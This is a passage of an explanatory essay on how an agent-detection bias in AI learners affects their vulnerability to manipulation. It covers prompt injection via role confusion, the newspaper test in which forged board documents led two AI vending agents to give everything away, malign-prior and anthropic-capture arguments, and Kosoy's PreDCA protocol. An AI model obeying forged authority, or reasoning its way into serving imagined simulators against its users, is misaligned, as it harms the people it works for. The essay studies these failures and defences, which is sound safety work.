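The program now infers that people prefer long answers, when in fact they prefer short ones just as strongly. As with the vending machine, we can't detect the mistake from the formula.

The program could instead weight each vote by the probability that a real person cast it. If it gives each of the 50 suspicious accounts a 30% chance of being real, they add 15 votes for long answers, and short answers win 60 to 55. An agent bias that raised the estimate to 80% would undo this protection, because the same accounts would add 40 votes and long answers would win 80 to 60.

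Weighting votes makes cheating harder but doesn't prevent it. A manipulator needs 21 fake users to outvote the real majority at full weight, and 67 at 30% weight. Weighting can also discount the votes of real people. If those 50 accounts belonged to real newcomers, long answers would still lose despite a true majority of 90 to 60.

The weighting also treats the accounts as independent. But if one person made all 50, all of them are fake. Evidence that they share an author, such as identical wording, should lower the weight of the whole group.

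### False signs of authority

A manipulator can steer a learner without inventing a person, by persuading it that a real message comes from someone it ought to obey. Software usually labels the text that a language model reads so that the model can tell a user's request from, say, the contents of a web page. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models judge who is speaking by how the text sounds, not by its label. A manipulator can easily imitate a style, but only the software is supposed to control the label.

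In a *Wall Street Journal* test, false authority misled two AI agents that ran a vending business for the newspaper's staff. Claudius ran the business, and Seymour Cash supervised it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5, ordered a live fish* reports that Claudius lost more than $1,000 within three weeks, even with this supervision. To Vima, which carried the newspaper's story, reports that a journalist gave Claudius forged papers in which the company's board suspended Seymour's powers and stopped all for-profit sales. Claudius passed this on, Seymour eventually accepted it, and everything became free.

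The journalist had named real colleagues as board members but invented the board's decision. Adding a supervisor didn't help, because both agents accepted the same documents. The episode isn't clear evidence of an agent bias. Anthropic and its partner Andon suggested that Claudius may have had too much text to keep track of, and any system that trusts official-looking documents could make the same mistake.

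### Hiding an agent behind an accident

A manipulator can also make deliberate acts look like accidents. *Realistic and complex visual chasing behaviors trigger the perception of intentionality* describes earlier experiments in which people were less likely to see a chase if the pursuer sometimes moved at random. In the paper's own experiment, people were better at picking out the disc being chased than the one chasing it. An investigator who can't identify a hidden attacker may similarly learn more by looking at who keeps getting hurt.

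Hiding well requires thinking about what the observer knows. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (2022) studies games in which players belong to secret teams. In one example, a red player can see a character called the general. A certain move will give red away if a blue player knows this but may be safe otherwise, so red's choice depends on what it thinks blue knows. The deceiving program assumes that the other players use Bayes' rule and works out how each move would change their beliefs. Careful reasoning doesn't protect them if the deceiver can find moves that an innocent player would make just as often.

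A saboteur who wants to look innocent can do only limited damage. Suppose ships' anchors accidentally cut ten cables a year in some sea, and a saboteur cuts two more in bad weather. Each cut has only a one in six chance of being deliberate, and if the accidents are independent, accidents alone would cut 12 or more cables in about 30% of years. But if the saboteur cuts eight cables, the total is 18, and accidents alone would cut that many or more in only about 1.4% of years.

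Following a proposal by Kenton and colleagues, an investigator could also change what the cuts achieve by moving important traffic to another cable. Accidental cuts would continue in the same places, while a saboteur who learned of the change would start cutting the other cable.

### Would an agent bias make a learner more suspicious?

There is a fair objection to the claim that an agent bias makes a learner easier to fool, and it is partly right. A manipulator is also an agent, so a learner that looks for agents everywhere might notice one sooner.

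Suppose an office assistant receives a message telling it to cancel an order. The message could come from a manager, a forger, or a software fault that has re-sent an old instruction. The table shows the assistant's beliefs when its odds are accurate and when an agent bias quadruples the odds it gives to both the manager and the forger relative to the fault.

| Source of the message | Accurate odds | With an agent bias |
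|---|---|---|
| Manager | 30% | 55% |
| Forger | 10% | 18% |
| Software fault | 60% | 27% |

The bias makes the assistant more suspicious that a forger wrote the message, as the objection predicts. But it also makes the assistant more confident that the manager wrote it, and the manager is still three times as likely as the forger. If the assistant obeys whenever it thinks the manager probably wrote the message, the bias makes it obey.

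A more careful assistant would weigh the consequences. The bias then makes it readier to obey if

(odds of manager to forger) × (benefit of obeying the manager) > (harm of obeying the forger)

With odds of 3 to 1 in favour of the manager over a forger, the bias makes the assistant more likely to obey as long as obeying a forger would do less than three times as much harm as obeying the manager would do good. Cancelling an order for paper probably meets that condition, but transferring the company's savings doesn't, so the bias makes the assistant more cautious about the transfer. This assumes that the assistant has considered forgery. If it considers only the manager and a fault as explanations, the bias always makes it more likely to obey.

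The bias is most useful against a hidden saboteur, because the learner is choosing between an agent and an accident, and the saboteur isn't impersonating anyone the learner wants to obey. Even then, it helps only if sabotage is more common than the learner would otherwise assume, or if missing it would be much worse than making a false accusation. If accidents are far more common than sabotage, most of the extra suspicion will fall on innocent people.

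To resist forgers, a learner needs a better way to tell them from the people they imitate, and a general readiness to see agents doesn't provide one. Assigning a higher probability to forgery specifically would help in some cases, but a manipulator could exploit that too. Someone who wanted the assistant to ignore the manager could send a few clumsy forgeries in the manager's name and wait for the assistant to stop trusting the real messages.

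*ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024) proposes reducing deception by detecting anomalies, meaning behaviour the learner doesn't expect. Such a check could expose a forger who asks for something the manager never would. It would miss a forger who had studied the manager's habits, and it would delay a manager with a good reason for an unusual request.

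## Hidden creators and simulators as explanations

Some AI researchers worry about agents who, unlike a forger writing to the office assistant, could steer a learner without sending it anything. The learner would infer that such agents might exist and might be producing everything it observes, and conclude that it had better do what they want. This is a version of the simulation hypothesis, the idea that other agents run a computation that produces the learner's observations.

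The worry about hidden creators and simulators rests on thought experiments about ideal learners, and researchers disagree about whether it applies to any AI that people could build. But a learner that favours agent explanations would also favour the explanation that a hidden creator or simulator is behind what it observes.

### The shortest program that fits

Orseau and colleagues considered writing every explanation as a computer program and halving its weight for each extra bit. That weighting is the Solomonoff prior, which gives any string of data the probability

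P(data) = sum of 2^(−length in bits) over every program that prints the data

Solomonoff induction combines two rules mentioned in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026): prefer the simplest explanation that fits, and don't discard any explanation that fits. Suppose a learner has seen 0101 and only two programs could have printed it. One is 10 bits long and prints 0 next, and the other is 13 bits long and prints 1. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so the shorter program has 2³ = 8 times the weight of the longer one, and the learner expects a 0 with probability 8/9.

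Because the prior doesn't depend on running time, it allows some strange explanations. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), Mark Xu asks how a learner using this prior would predict what somebody types next. A program that described the typist and the surrounding room in full would take a huge number of bits. A program that simulated the whole universe from its laws of physics and initial state, with directions for finding the typist, might be shorter.

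An even shorter program might simulate a different universe with simpler laws, in which intelligent beings have evolved and are simulating ours. Xu compares this to a clumsy programming language that makes you type every letter of a command ten times but has one command that runs ordinary Python. The shortest way to write almost any long program in that language is to use that command and write the rest in Python.

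### Agents inside the program

Xu's post restates an argument by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that the beings in such a universe could deliberately influence the predictions of the Solomonoff prior. If their laws of physics are simple, they can work out that a short program describes their universe, and that their actions affect the predictions of anyone who uses the prior. People could do the same. One of the programs in the prior simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, prints 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 if there isn't. Anyone who put iron there would very slightly change what the prior predicts.

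The beings would look for a learner in another universe that was about to use the prior for an important decision. They would simulate its history and write out exactly what it had observed, in a place that a short program would read from. Their universe would then be one of the explanations that fit the learner's data. They would then write whatever continuation led the learner to act as they wanted. Nothing passes between the two universes, so the beings have influence only because the learner gives weight to their universe as an explanation.

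Xu argues that a program with beings inside it can predict correctly and then cheat without anyone writing the cheating into it, because the beings decide to cheat. A mindless device would need extra bits to specify when to go wrong, which would make its program longer than one that keeps predicting correctly.

Xu guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes could specify a universe in which intelligent life evolves. Picking out one important decision by someone who uses the prior might take a million bytes, so adding the beings seems to take few bytes by comparison. Both guesses are very rough. The lower figure comes from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by simple rules, and nobody knows how many bits it would take to produce intelligent life in it.

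The argument depends on which of two descriptions is shorter:

- **Physical explanation:** our laws of physics, plus directions to this learner.
- **Simulation:** the simulators' laws of physics, plus directions to their output, plus whatever it takes to pick out this learner from the others they might target.

A physical explanation of a learner's data has to specify where in the universe the data comes from, and that could take a long description. A Solomonoff learner doesn't assume that it is running on a computer, so it has to consider even the inside of a star as a possible source. Simulators would target only learners that make important decisions, which narrows the search for the right location. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) gives this as the reason for taking the argument more seriously than before, though it also compares the argument to "I think,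 therefore God exists." The post leaves open whether narrowing the search shortens the description enough to offset the added length of a second set of physical laws.

### Anthropic capture

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a related danger, which he called anthropic capture. The name refers to anthropic reasoning, which means inferring things from the fact that you are the one observing, and not to the company Anthropic. According to Habdank's summary in *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026), an AI with modest goals may think it is quite likely to be in a simulation, and so behave in ways it expects the simulators to reward.

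Capture doesn't require the Solomonoff prior. *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) tells a story about a superintelligent Oracle that honestly predicts the outcomes of decisions. People ask it whether their president will be happier in ten years if they fight a neighbouring alien civilisation or give in to its demands. By ordinary calculation, they should fight. But the Oracle reasons that simulating an Oracle at a pivotal moment takes few resources, so most Oracles in its position are probably simulated, and that the simulators' most likely purpose is to influence the real ones. It estimates what the typical simulator would want and concludes that this is closer to what the aliens want than to what the people want. The simulators would therefore show it a happy president if it recommended surrender, so it predicts that surrender will turn out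 well.

A farmer loses his planet to the aliens and objects that nobody would simulate him in such detail just to fool an Oracle. The Oracle agrees that this would be a good point if the farmer existed. They have different evidence, because the farmer knows that he exists and the Oracle doesn't know that the farmer does.

The post argues that the people also made a mistake in asking which decision would probably look good afterwards, when they wanted the one that would do the most good. Suppose the Oracle is 99% sure it is in a simulation, where the right decision is worth 1 point, while in the real world it is worth 1,000. The real world then contributes 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 points to the expected value and the simulation only 0.99, so an Oracle asked to do the most good should decide as if the aliens were real. Changing the question doesn't help if the learner thinks the simulators can offer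 more than the real world contains.

Habdank wants to make AI safer by teaching it "Simulation Theology", the belief that a being outside our universe runs the universe as a simulation to train human minds, much as engineers train robots in simulated worlds. In this belief system, the being sees everything and would end the simulation, and the AI with it, if humanity stopped supplying useful experience. Part of the motivation is that models behave better when they think somebody is testing them. Habdank proposes experiments but reports no results.

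The belief protects people only while the AI agrees with Habdank about what the simulator wants. Habdank cites the economist Robin Hanson, who argued that people who might be living in a simulation should live more for today, try to be more entertaining and care less about others. Habdank's simulator wants minds with "resilience under adversity", so an AI might decide that a few disasters would improve the training. Habdank replies that the AI can't know how much harm the simulator would tolerate, so it must do none. But the same uncertainty could lead an AI to worry that it is providing too little adversity.

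### What an agent bias adds

An invented example shows how an agent bias would affect the weight of such hypotheses. Suppose the shortest simulation hypothesis is 20 bits longer than the shortest physical explanation of the same data. Without a bias, the prior odds of a simulation are 2^−20, or about one in a million. Now suppose a designer follows Dobrev's advice and multiplies the weight of an explanation by 1,000 for each agent it adds:

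odds of a simulation = 2^(−extra bits) × 1,000^(extra agents)

| Extra agents in the simulation hypothesis | Odds of a simulation |
|---|---|
| None credited (no bias) | 1 to 1,000,000 |
| One | 1 to 1,000 |
| Two | about even |
| Three | 1,000 to 1 |

The designer may only have wanted the learner to notice lions. The learner can look for one, and the evidence will soon correct a bad prior, as it did for the triangle that ran in circles on the grid. But until the simulators interfere, a perfect simulation predicts the same observations as the physical explanation, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the learner keeps whatever prior odds the designer gave it.

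A bonus for each agent is especially dangerous because an explanation can add simulators with little added complexity. "A committee of three runs the simulation" takes only a few more bits than "someone runs the simulation", but in this example the bonuses for the two extra agents make the hypothesis a million times as likely. A single bonus for any explanation that cites a goal would avoid this, although it would still raise the odds from one in a million to one in a thousand.

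### Looking for the AI's creators

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed a protocol that uses agent detection to remove simulators. It is called PreDCA, short for Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance, and the test for finding a human operator inside a world model borrows from it. The AI would follow four steps:

1. For each hypothesis about the universe, find the AI's precursors, meaning the agents who could have prevented it from existing by acting differently.
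2. If any precursor is definitely not a human, an animal or an earlier AI, discard the hypothesis, because it is probably a malign simulation.
3. In the hypotheses that remain, work out which precursors are human.
4. Infer what those humans want, combine their goals, and pursue the result.

The engineers who built the AI are precursors, because they could have chosen not to build it. Their grandmothers are also precursors, because they could have chosen not to have children. A simulator would be one too, because it could have run something else.

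The protocol needs hypotheses that specify which programs a universe is running. Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* provides a mathematical tool for this, the "bridge transform", which roughly counts a program as running if the universe would look different had the program given a different output. These hypotheses describe the whole universe from outside, with the AI as one program among others. They don't need separate instructions for locating the AI's sensors, so Kosoy expects simulation hypotheses to lose the enormous advantage they get from being shorter.

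An "infra-Bayesian" AI can consider a set of probability distributions when it doesn't know which one applies. AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) discusses a sequence in which every other bit is unpredictable. A learner whose prior treats those bits as fair coin tosses has ruled out the possibility that two thirds of them are zeros, but an infra-Bayesian learner can keep that possibility in its set.

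PreDCA depends heavily on how well the AI detects agents. If it misses a simulator, a malign hypothesis passes the filter, and even rare misses could matter. Suppose malign hypotheses start with an advantage of 30 bits, or about a billion to one, and the filter removes all but a millionth of their weight. They would still be about 1,000 times as likely as the true hypothesis. The protocol therefore also needs Kosoy's other idea, which reduces the advantage before filtering.

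A false alarm can be just as harmful. Natural selection produced the humans who built the AI, and it can look like a designer. A detector that mistook it for an agent would classify it as a precursor that is not a human, animal or AI, and would then reject every hypothesis in which humans evolved, including the true one. Other physical phenomena may cause similar errors. The LessWrong commenter dxu tests proposed definitions of agency by asking whether they would count a black hole as an agent, and finds that several do.

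Making the detector more sensitive would reduce misses and increase false alarms. This differs from giving agent explanations a bonus in the prior, which makes simulation hypotheses more likely before the filter is applied. The detector's sensitivity only affects which hypotheses the filter removes, so a designer could want a more sensitive detector without the bonus.

### Kosoy's doubts and a critic's

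Kosoy names three main weaknesses. The definition of a precursor may have serious gaps. For example, if a hypothesis treats it as certain that someone creates the AI, asking what would happen if they didn't leads to a contradiction. Kosoy also had no concrete plan for a classifier good enough to tell humans from malign agents. Finally, once the AI was confident it had found its users and their goals, it would let them correct it only as far as those goals required. If it had identified the wrong agent, the real users might be unable to stop it.

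A published critique adds that the AI may detect programs that nobody is running. Suppose one program tries to prove that a set of mathematical rules is consistent, another tries to find a contradiction in the same rules, and only the first is running. Each program's answer determines the other's, so if the second program's output were different, the first one's would be too, and the universe would look different. By the test above, both programs count as running. If this can happen with people or simulators, the AI could detect an agent that doesn't exist.

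Kosoy replied that a person does much more than give one answer. Suppose a computer shocks someone in a room if it finds a contradiction, and we learn only whether they screamed. A program that only searched for the contradiction could produce the same yes-or-no answer. But a universe with a person in the room also contains the computations behind everything else that person thinks and does, and the bridge transform would find those only where the person existed. This answers the worry about mistaking a simple calculation for a person, but it doesn't resolve the case of the two mathematical programs.

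The critique also questions whether any classifier could search such a vast number of hypotheses for attackers, some of which might closely imitate humans. Kosoy had by then stopped relying on a detailed model of human thinking. The newer version looks for a user whose observations closely follow the AI's actions and whose actions quickly reach the AI. It discards any hypothesis that doesn't contain exactly one such user. A simulator couldn't easily take the user's place, because a simulation has to reproduce everything the AI can see, including how the user responds to it.

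The critic suggested that a simulator might delay the user's responses by too little for the AI to notice. Kosoy answered that a slight delay would still leave the user close enough to count. Kosoy was more worried about a simulation that contained only a rough sketch of the user, because the AI might not recognize the sketch as an agent at all. The protection would then fail because the AI missed an agent, even though the simulator had never disguised itself.

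Kosoy also conjectures that an AI and a user who share a universe and can each see what the other sees would reach compatible beliefs. If so, the AI would believe in simulators only if its user had good reason to believe in them too, which would prevent the quarrel between the Oracle and the farmer. But the proof might require the AI and the user to already have similar goals, which is what the protocol is meant to achieve. Kosoy compares the task to cryptography, where a protocol can resist a vast range of attacks, and hopes to turn the informal arguments into a theorem.

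### Would simulators bother?

Christiano's argument depends on demanding assumptions about the simulators. According to *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, a 2025 post, their universe must have simple laws of physics, intelligent life that evolves fairly early, and a great deal of computing power. The simulators must also care about influencing universes they can never visit, even though they could use that computing power for something in their own. The post concludes that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

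Different simulators might also want opposite things, so that their influence cancels out. Xu replies that the simplest universe could outweigh all the others, or that only a few simulators would care about any particular decision. But even if one universe dominates, that doesn't help the learner much, because the learner would still have to work out what its simulators want.

A learner could discourage simulators by refusing to do what they want, since they would then gain nothing by simulating it. One commenter on the 2025 post defends this approach. Another objects that a learner can't decide to ignore a belief on the grounds that somebody may have planted it. A malign hypothesis looks to the learner like any other belief about the world, and the learner needs beliefs to choose its actions.

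Even willing simulators may lack the precision to imitate a real history. They don't know exactly which histories occurred elsewhere, so most of the worlds they simulate will differ from any real one. dxu argues that a Solomonoff learner would therefore expect most simulations to look noticeably simulated, and should count an ordinary-looking world as evidence against being in one. dxu adds that a program that simulates physics and then finds a simulation inside it must be longer than one that simulates physics and finds the real world directly. This is convincing if both programs use the same physics and can find their targets equally easily, a condition Christiano denies. dxu also accepts that the precision argument may not apply to limited learners, which can't tell a very good simulation from a perfect one.

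Ordinary evidence should count against the hypothesis that simulators interfere often. Suppose such a hypothesis gives a 10% chance of a visible intervention each day. After 100 days without one, its odds have fallen to 0.9^100, or about 1/38,000, of their starting value. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* gives the general result that if a computer could in principle generate the true pattern, the Solomonoff prior will predict it accurately after enough observations.

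This guarantee limits the learner's total surprise, but not when its remaining mistakes will happen. If the program for the true pattern is 1,000 bits long, the total can't exceed 1,000 bits. An outcome to which the learner gave a probability of one in 1,000 adds about 10 bits, so it could make 100 such mistakes. Simulators who predicted perfectly until one crucial decision would need it to make only one. The guarantee also assumes a world that a computer could simulate, and no computer can fully simulate a world containing a true Solomonoff learner, because no program can compute that learner's predictions exactly.

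The 2025 post argues that crucial moments simple enough to specify in a short program must eventually become rare, so the learner should slowly stop expecting interventions. It quotes Wei Dai's suggestion, made in reply, that simulators could end each altered simulation and restart from an untouched copy. Simulations would then keep their share of the weight however long the real world went without interference.

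The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Are we living in a computer simulation?*, would give little initial weight to the idea that we are in a simulation. He compares it to the possibility that everything will turn into plum jam tomorrow, which also fits all our evidence so far. He also asks why, even if we are in a simulation, we should assume that anyone is running it on purpose or that we know what they want. Bostrom's Simulation Argument doesn't settle this because, as T. Thomas points out, it isn't strictly an argument that we are in a simulation, though it suggests such an argument.

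Schwarz's question about motives is a serious problem for anthropic capture. A camper can watch the tumbleweed, but the Oracle has to use a theory about which civilisations are common to infer the goals of beings it has never observed. If it can't do that, believing in simulators gives it no reason to prefer surrender to war. An agent bias worsens the problem if it makes the learner confident that there is a goal to find.

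No real AI can compute the Solomonoff prior, and a version with a limit on running time would exclude most simulated universes, along with an exact simulation of our own. Kosoy doesn't think this makes real systems safe, because a learner could reason about simulators without running their universe, as the Oracle did. Kosoy thinks the learner would need only a preference for simple explanations, a tendency to explain its own observations in particular, and enough intelligence to work out which simulators are likely.

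In reply, one critic doubted that any argument about simulators could persuade them to stab their own family. Kosoy answered that people do counterintuitive things because they believe that gods will send them to heaven or hell. That is a fair point about people, but it doesn't show that an AI would reach such a belief through this kind of reasoning. The route from simple explanations to obedience has many steps, and the learner could reject any of them. According to the post that tells the Oracle's story, the problem will probably have little practical importance for some time, and there are more ordinary reasons why truthful Oracles are hard to build and dangerous to rely on.

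### An atheist prior

A blunter defence is an "atheist prior", which excludes any hypothesis in which simulators produce the learner's observations. This would remove the advantage that an agent bias gives to hidden creators, and the learner wouldn't need to infer the creators' goals. But the learner would still have to recognise a simulator to exclude it, so this defence would have the same misses and false alarms as PreDCA.

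Setting the prior odds of a simulation to zero would also prevent the learner from ever revising them, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. Kosoy imagines finding that a constant of nature has exactly the value that simulators would prefer, when no other theory explains it. An atheist learner would have to ignore this evidence. With prior odds of 2^−100, the learner could still dismiss nearly every story about simulators, but it would accept one if the evidence favoured it by more than 2^100 to 1.

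A strict atheist prior would also be wrong about some simulations that certainly exist. Developers test AI systems in invented offices with invented colleagues, where unseen agents produce the system's observations. A system that could not believe in those agents would treat a staged emergency as a real one. Developers might welcome that, because they would see how the system behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. To get the same result without giving it a false belief, they would have to make it behave equally well whether or not it suspects one.

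## How strong the bias should be, and how to test it

The bias should be strong enough that the learner can recognize a simulator when a developer is running one, but weak enough that it doesn't infer one everywhere, which would make it wrong most of the time. To set this level, a designer has to decide how much probability the learner should assign to an agent, and how high that probability must be before the learner acts as if an agent were there. The designer should normally consider the consequences of mistakes only in the second decision.

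### When to act as if an agent is there

Suppose a walker in the long grass thinks there is a probability p that a lion made a rustle. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, meaning how much worse it is to run from the wind than to ignore it. Let M be the cost of a miss, meaning how much worse it is to ignore a lion than to run from it. Running is the better choice when

p × M > (1 − p) × F

which rearranges to

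p > F / (F + M)

If F is 1 and M is 99, the walker should run whenever the chance of a lion exceeds 1%. At a 2% chance, the walker is right to run, even though it will be only the wind 98 times in 100. If running wouldn't save anyone from a lion, M is close to zero and the walker has no reason to run, however dangerous the lion is.

If the threshold for running already reflects the harm of being eaten, raising the learner's prior as well counts that harm twice. Suppose that lions cause 0.1% of rustles and the learner runs when the probability of a lion reaches 1%. A learner with the correct prior will run only if it hears something about ten times as likely to come from a lion as from the wind. If its designer raises the prior to 5% and leaves the threshold at 1%, the learner will run from every rustle before weighing any evidence. Over 1,000 rustles, it will run from the wind 999 times and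 lose 999 points. A deaf learner with the correct prior would never run, and would lose only 99 points to the one lion.

Raising the prior from 0.1% to 5% multiplies the odds of a lion by about 53. For this one decision, that has the same effect as keeping an accurate prior and treating a miss as 53 times as harmful as it is. The designer could cancel the error by raising the threshold to about 35%.

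That repair fails once the learner uses its belief for anything else. Suppose it also decides whether to close the footpath to the village, and that closing the path when there is no lion is as bad as leaving it open when there is one. It should then close the path only if the chance of a lion is above 50%. If a rustle is 20 times as likely when there is a lion as when there isn't, the accurate learner puts the chance of a lion at 2%, so it runs but leaves the path open. The learner with the inflated prior puts the chance at 51% and closes the path.

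### What evolution would have favoured

Error management theory is the usual reason for expecting people to have distorted beliefs. The psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss introduced it, and Haselton later extended it with Daniel Nettle. Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020) explain in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* that, on this theory, people still process evidence in the way that protected their ancestors from the more harmful of two errors, even where the harms have changed. Someone who sees a long dark shape on a path would therefore overestimate the chance that it is a snake, even in a country with no dangerous snakes.

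The right direction for the bias depends entirely on how much harm each kind of error does, and estimates of that harm are often guesses. *The Interpersonal ELIZA Effect* uses the theory to explain why people are quick to feel that someone understands them. Missing a partner who does understand you would lose you the relationship, while imagining one wastes some effort. But the paper acknowledges that it assumes this difference without demonstrating it. *Sharing conspiracy theories and staying in power* describes a similar argument that people evolved to over-detect plots against them, because missing a real plot could be fatal and imagining one typically does less harm. Yet a false accusation can turn a harmless neighbour into an enemy, so the harm from a false alarm (F) may not be small.

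The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse makes a related point about defences such as fear, which he calls the smoke-detector principle. A smoke alarm sensitive enough to catch every fire will also go off when somebody burns the toast, and people accept this because a missed fire is much worse. A healthy fear response should likewise produce many false alarms. The principle justifies a sensitive alarm, but it doesn't justify believing that the house is on fire when the alarm sounds and you can see burnt toast.

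McKay and Efferson's objection, that cautious action doesn't require a distorted belief, depends on that difference. Efferson and colleagues illustrate it with a bet whose odds everyone knows. Charles has a 1% chance of paying Ryan $10,000, and Ryan has a 99% chance of paying Charles $1. Ryan should accept because he gains about $99 on average, even though he will nearly always lose a dollar. A stranger who watched him take such bets and lose might conclude that he overrates his chances, but he knows them exactly. Likewise, jumpy behaviour isn't evidence of a distorted belief.

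### A game with red and blue

Efferson and colleagues built a model to separate the effects of unequal stakes from those of biased belief. The world is in one of two states, such as "stick" or "snake". People take turns to receive a private clue, update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, and choose how to act. Unequal stakes change what they gain or lose by each choice. A cognitive bias makes them perceive some stick clues as snake clues without knowing it.

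In the model, making one kind of error worse than the other strongly affected choices whatever people believed, and most of the effect appeared as soon as one error was slightly worse. Only a strong bias consistently drove beliefs away from the truth. Suppose no agent is there, and a learner thinks its clues are right 60% of the time, so it expects four in ten to be misleading. If a bias makes six in ten misleading, the learner will grow more confident that an agent is there the longer it looks. But if it thinks its clues are right 90% of the time, and the bias raises the misleading ones from one in ten to two, its belief will usually still move towards the truth.

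They then turned the model into a game at the University of Zurich, with 670 participants in 20 sessions. One participant rolled a die out of sight of the others. A one or a two made the state red, and any other number made it blue. The others, usually 34, guessed the colour in turn, each after seeing a private clue that was right 60% of the time. In some sessions, they won 3 Swiss francs for a right guess and lost 3 for a wrong one. In others, the stakes were 6 francs when the state was red, so missing red cost twice as much as missing blue.

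The researchers also varied whether the wording suggested an agent. Some participants read that their income would rise or fall, while others read "We will reward you" and "We will punish you" in the instructions for the red state. If people evolved to watch for hidden agents who hand out rewards and punishments, participants who read the second wording should have guessed red more often.

It had no detectable effect, whereas doubling the cost of missing red raised the share of red guesses from 16.9% to 58.8%. The threshold rule predicts a change of about that size. Someone using only their own clue should put the chance of red at 43% after a red clue and 25% after a blue one. With equal costs the threshold is 50%, so they should never guess red. Doubling the cost of missing red lowers the threshold to 33%, so they should guess red after every red clue, or about 47% of the time. Participants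 guessed red more often than the rule predicts in both conditions.

The experiment is good evidence that people respond to costs without an ancient bias, but weaker evidence that the bias doesn't exist. Participants already knew that researchers would pay them whichever colour came up, so the wording "we will punish you" didn't introduce a new agent. Efferson and colleagues accept that this wording may have failed to trigger a real bias, and they suggest a stronger version of the experiment in which real people play the hidden agents and imitate chance.

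In half of the treatments, participants could also see earlier guesses. This made little difference to the average, but when the penalty for missing red was larger, it made some groups settle on red and others on blue. The larger penalty exactly offset the fact that red was half as likely, so early guesses could lead a group to either color. A group of unbiased learners could likewise come to agree on an agent that isn't there, so learners that read one another's conclusions shouldn't be counted as independent sources of evidence.

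### When the learner can't do the sum

A distorted belief makes more sense in a learner that is too simple to weigh costs. Suppose a small robot can only ask which explanation is more likely and then act on it, which fixes its threshold at 50%. If a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, the designer can multiply the odds of an agent by 99. The robot then acts as if an agent is present when

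odds of an agent × (M / F) > 1

This is the threshold rule in another form. The designer has counted the costs only once, because the robot ignores them when it acts. This approach saves computation, and it might suit an animal that needs to react in a fraction of a second. But the multiplier is right for only one ratio of costs, so the same robot would close the footpath far too often.

A learner with little time has a better reason to be biased about what it considers first. Suppose it imagines ten possible causes of a noise, choosing each at random in proportion to its probability. It will overlook a cause with a one in 1,000 chance about 99% of the time. If that cause is a lion, the designer may want the learner to consider lions every time but still assign them a probability of one in 1,000. Guthrie's idea that people first try the interpretations that would matter most could work this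 way without distorting beliefs. But the learner may run out of time before it considers more likely causes, such as the wind.

A learner with enough resources to do the calculation should have an unbiased prior that matches the base rate. Its caution should come from a separate threshold for each decision.

### Why most detections can be wrong

Even a good detector's detections will mostly be wrong if agents are rare, just as most of GPT-5.2's suspicions would be wrong if few conversations were tests. Suppose agents cause 0.1% of events, and a detector notices 95% of those events but raises a false alarm in 5% of the others. In 100,000 events, it detects 95 of the 100 caused by agents and raises 4,995 false alarms, so only about 2% of its detections are right.

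Making the detector more sensitive would hardly help. Even if it found all 100 agents, only about 2% of its detections would be correct. Cutting its false alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise that to 16%. *Life on the Edge* (2025) works through the same probabilities for signs of life on other planets. It gives the effect of false alarms as a reason to prefer specific signs, which rarely occur without life, over sensitive ones, which life nearly always produces.

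A second detector can also help. If it is equally good and fully independent, and it also detects an agent, the chance that an agent is present rises from 2% to 27%. A third such detection raises it to 87%. The increases are much smaller if the detectors tend to make the same mistakes.

Whether 2% is high enough to act on depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm. The table shows how the same detector performs as the strength of evidence required to report an agent changes, assuming that the evidence follows the usual bell curves. A false alarm counts as 1 point of harm and a miss as 99.

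| Setting | Agents found out of 100 | False alarms | Detections that are right | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never reports an agent | 0 | 0 | none made | 9,900 |
| Very strict | 58 | 100 | 37% | about 4,300 |
| Strict | 83 | 999 | 8% | about 2,700 |
| Even | 95 | 4,995 | 2% | about 5,500 |
| Lax | 99 | 19,980 | 0.5% | about 20,100 |
| Always reports an agent | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% | 99,900 |

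The strict setting does the least total harm, even though it misses 17 agents and each miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Acting on a detection is justified only if it has at least a 1% chance of being right. Detections at the even setting are right 2% of the time on average, but the weakest of them fall below that 1% threshold.

This exposes a gap in the evolutionary argument for hyperactive agency detection. *Avoiding costly mistakes in groups* notes that either unequal costs or unequal base rates can give a decision-maker a response bias, and in this case they pull in opposite directions. A detector should lean towards "agent" only if

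M / F > (cases without an agent) / (cases with one)

When agents cause 0.1% of events, a miss must be more than 999 times as bad as a false alarm to justify a bias toward detecting agents. If lions cause one rustle in 100 and a miss is 99 times as bad, an ideal observer has no reason to lean either way. Defenders of the argument therefore need to know how often a rustle was a lion, in addition to showing that being eaten was much worse than running for nothing.

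### Little green men

Astronomers who search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) have to judge agent explanations without knowing the base rate, which may be zero. They have had some instructive false alarms.

In 1967 Jocelyn Bell, a graduate student at Cambridge, noticed some "scruff" on the paper charts from a new radio telescope. A faster recorder showed pulses 1⅓ seconds apart. In *Little Green Men, White Dwarfs or Pulsars?*, Bell Burnell (1979) recalls how the group tried to explain them. The source kept time with the stars, so it was unlikely to be on Earth, unless other astronomers were causing it. The group ruled out radar reflected off the Moon, satellites in peculiar orbits and a large corrugated metal building just south of the telescope. Two colleagues then picked up the pulses with a different telescope, which ruled out a fault in the instrument.

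Her supervisor, Antony Hewish, tested whether the pulses came from another civilisation. A transmitter on a planet would circle a star, so the pulses should arrive slightly closer together as the planet approached Earth and further apart as it receded. Hewish found only the effect of Earth's own orbit. Shortly before Christmas, Bell found a second pulsing source in another part of the sky. She thought it very unlikely that two civilisations would signal to the same planet at the same time and on the same improbable frequency.

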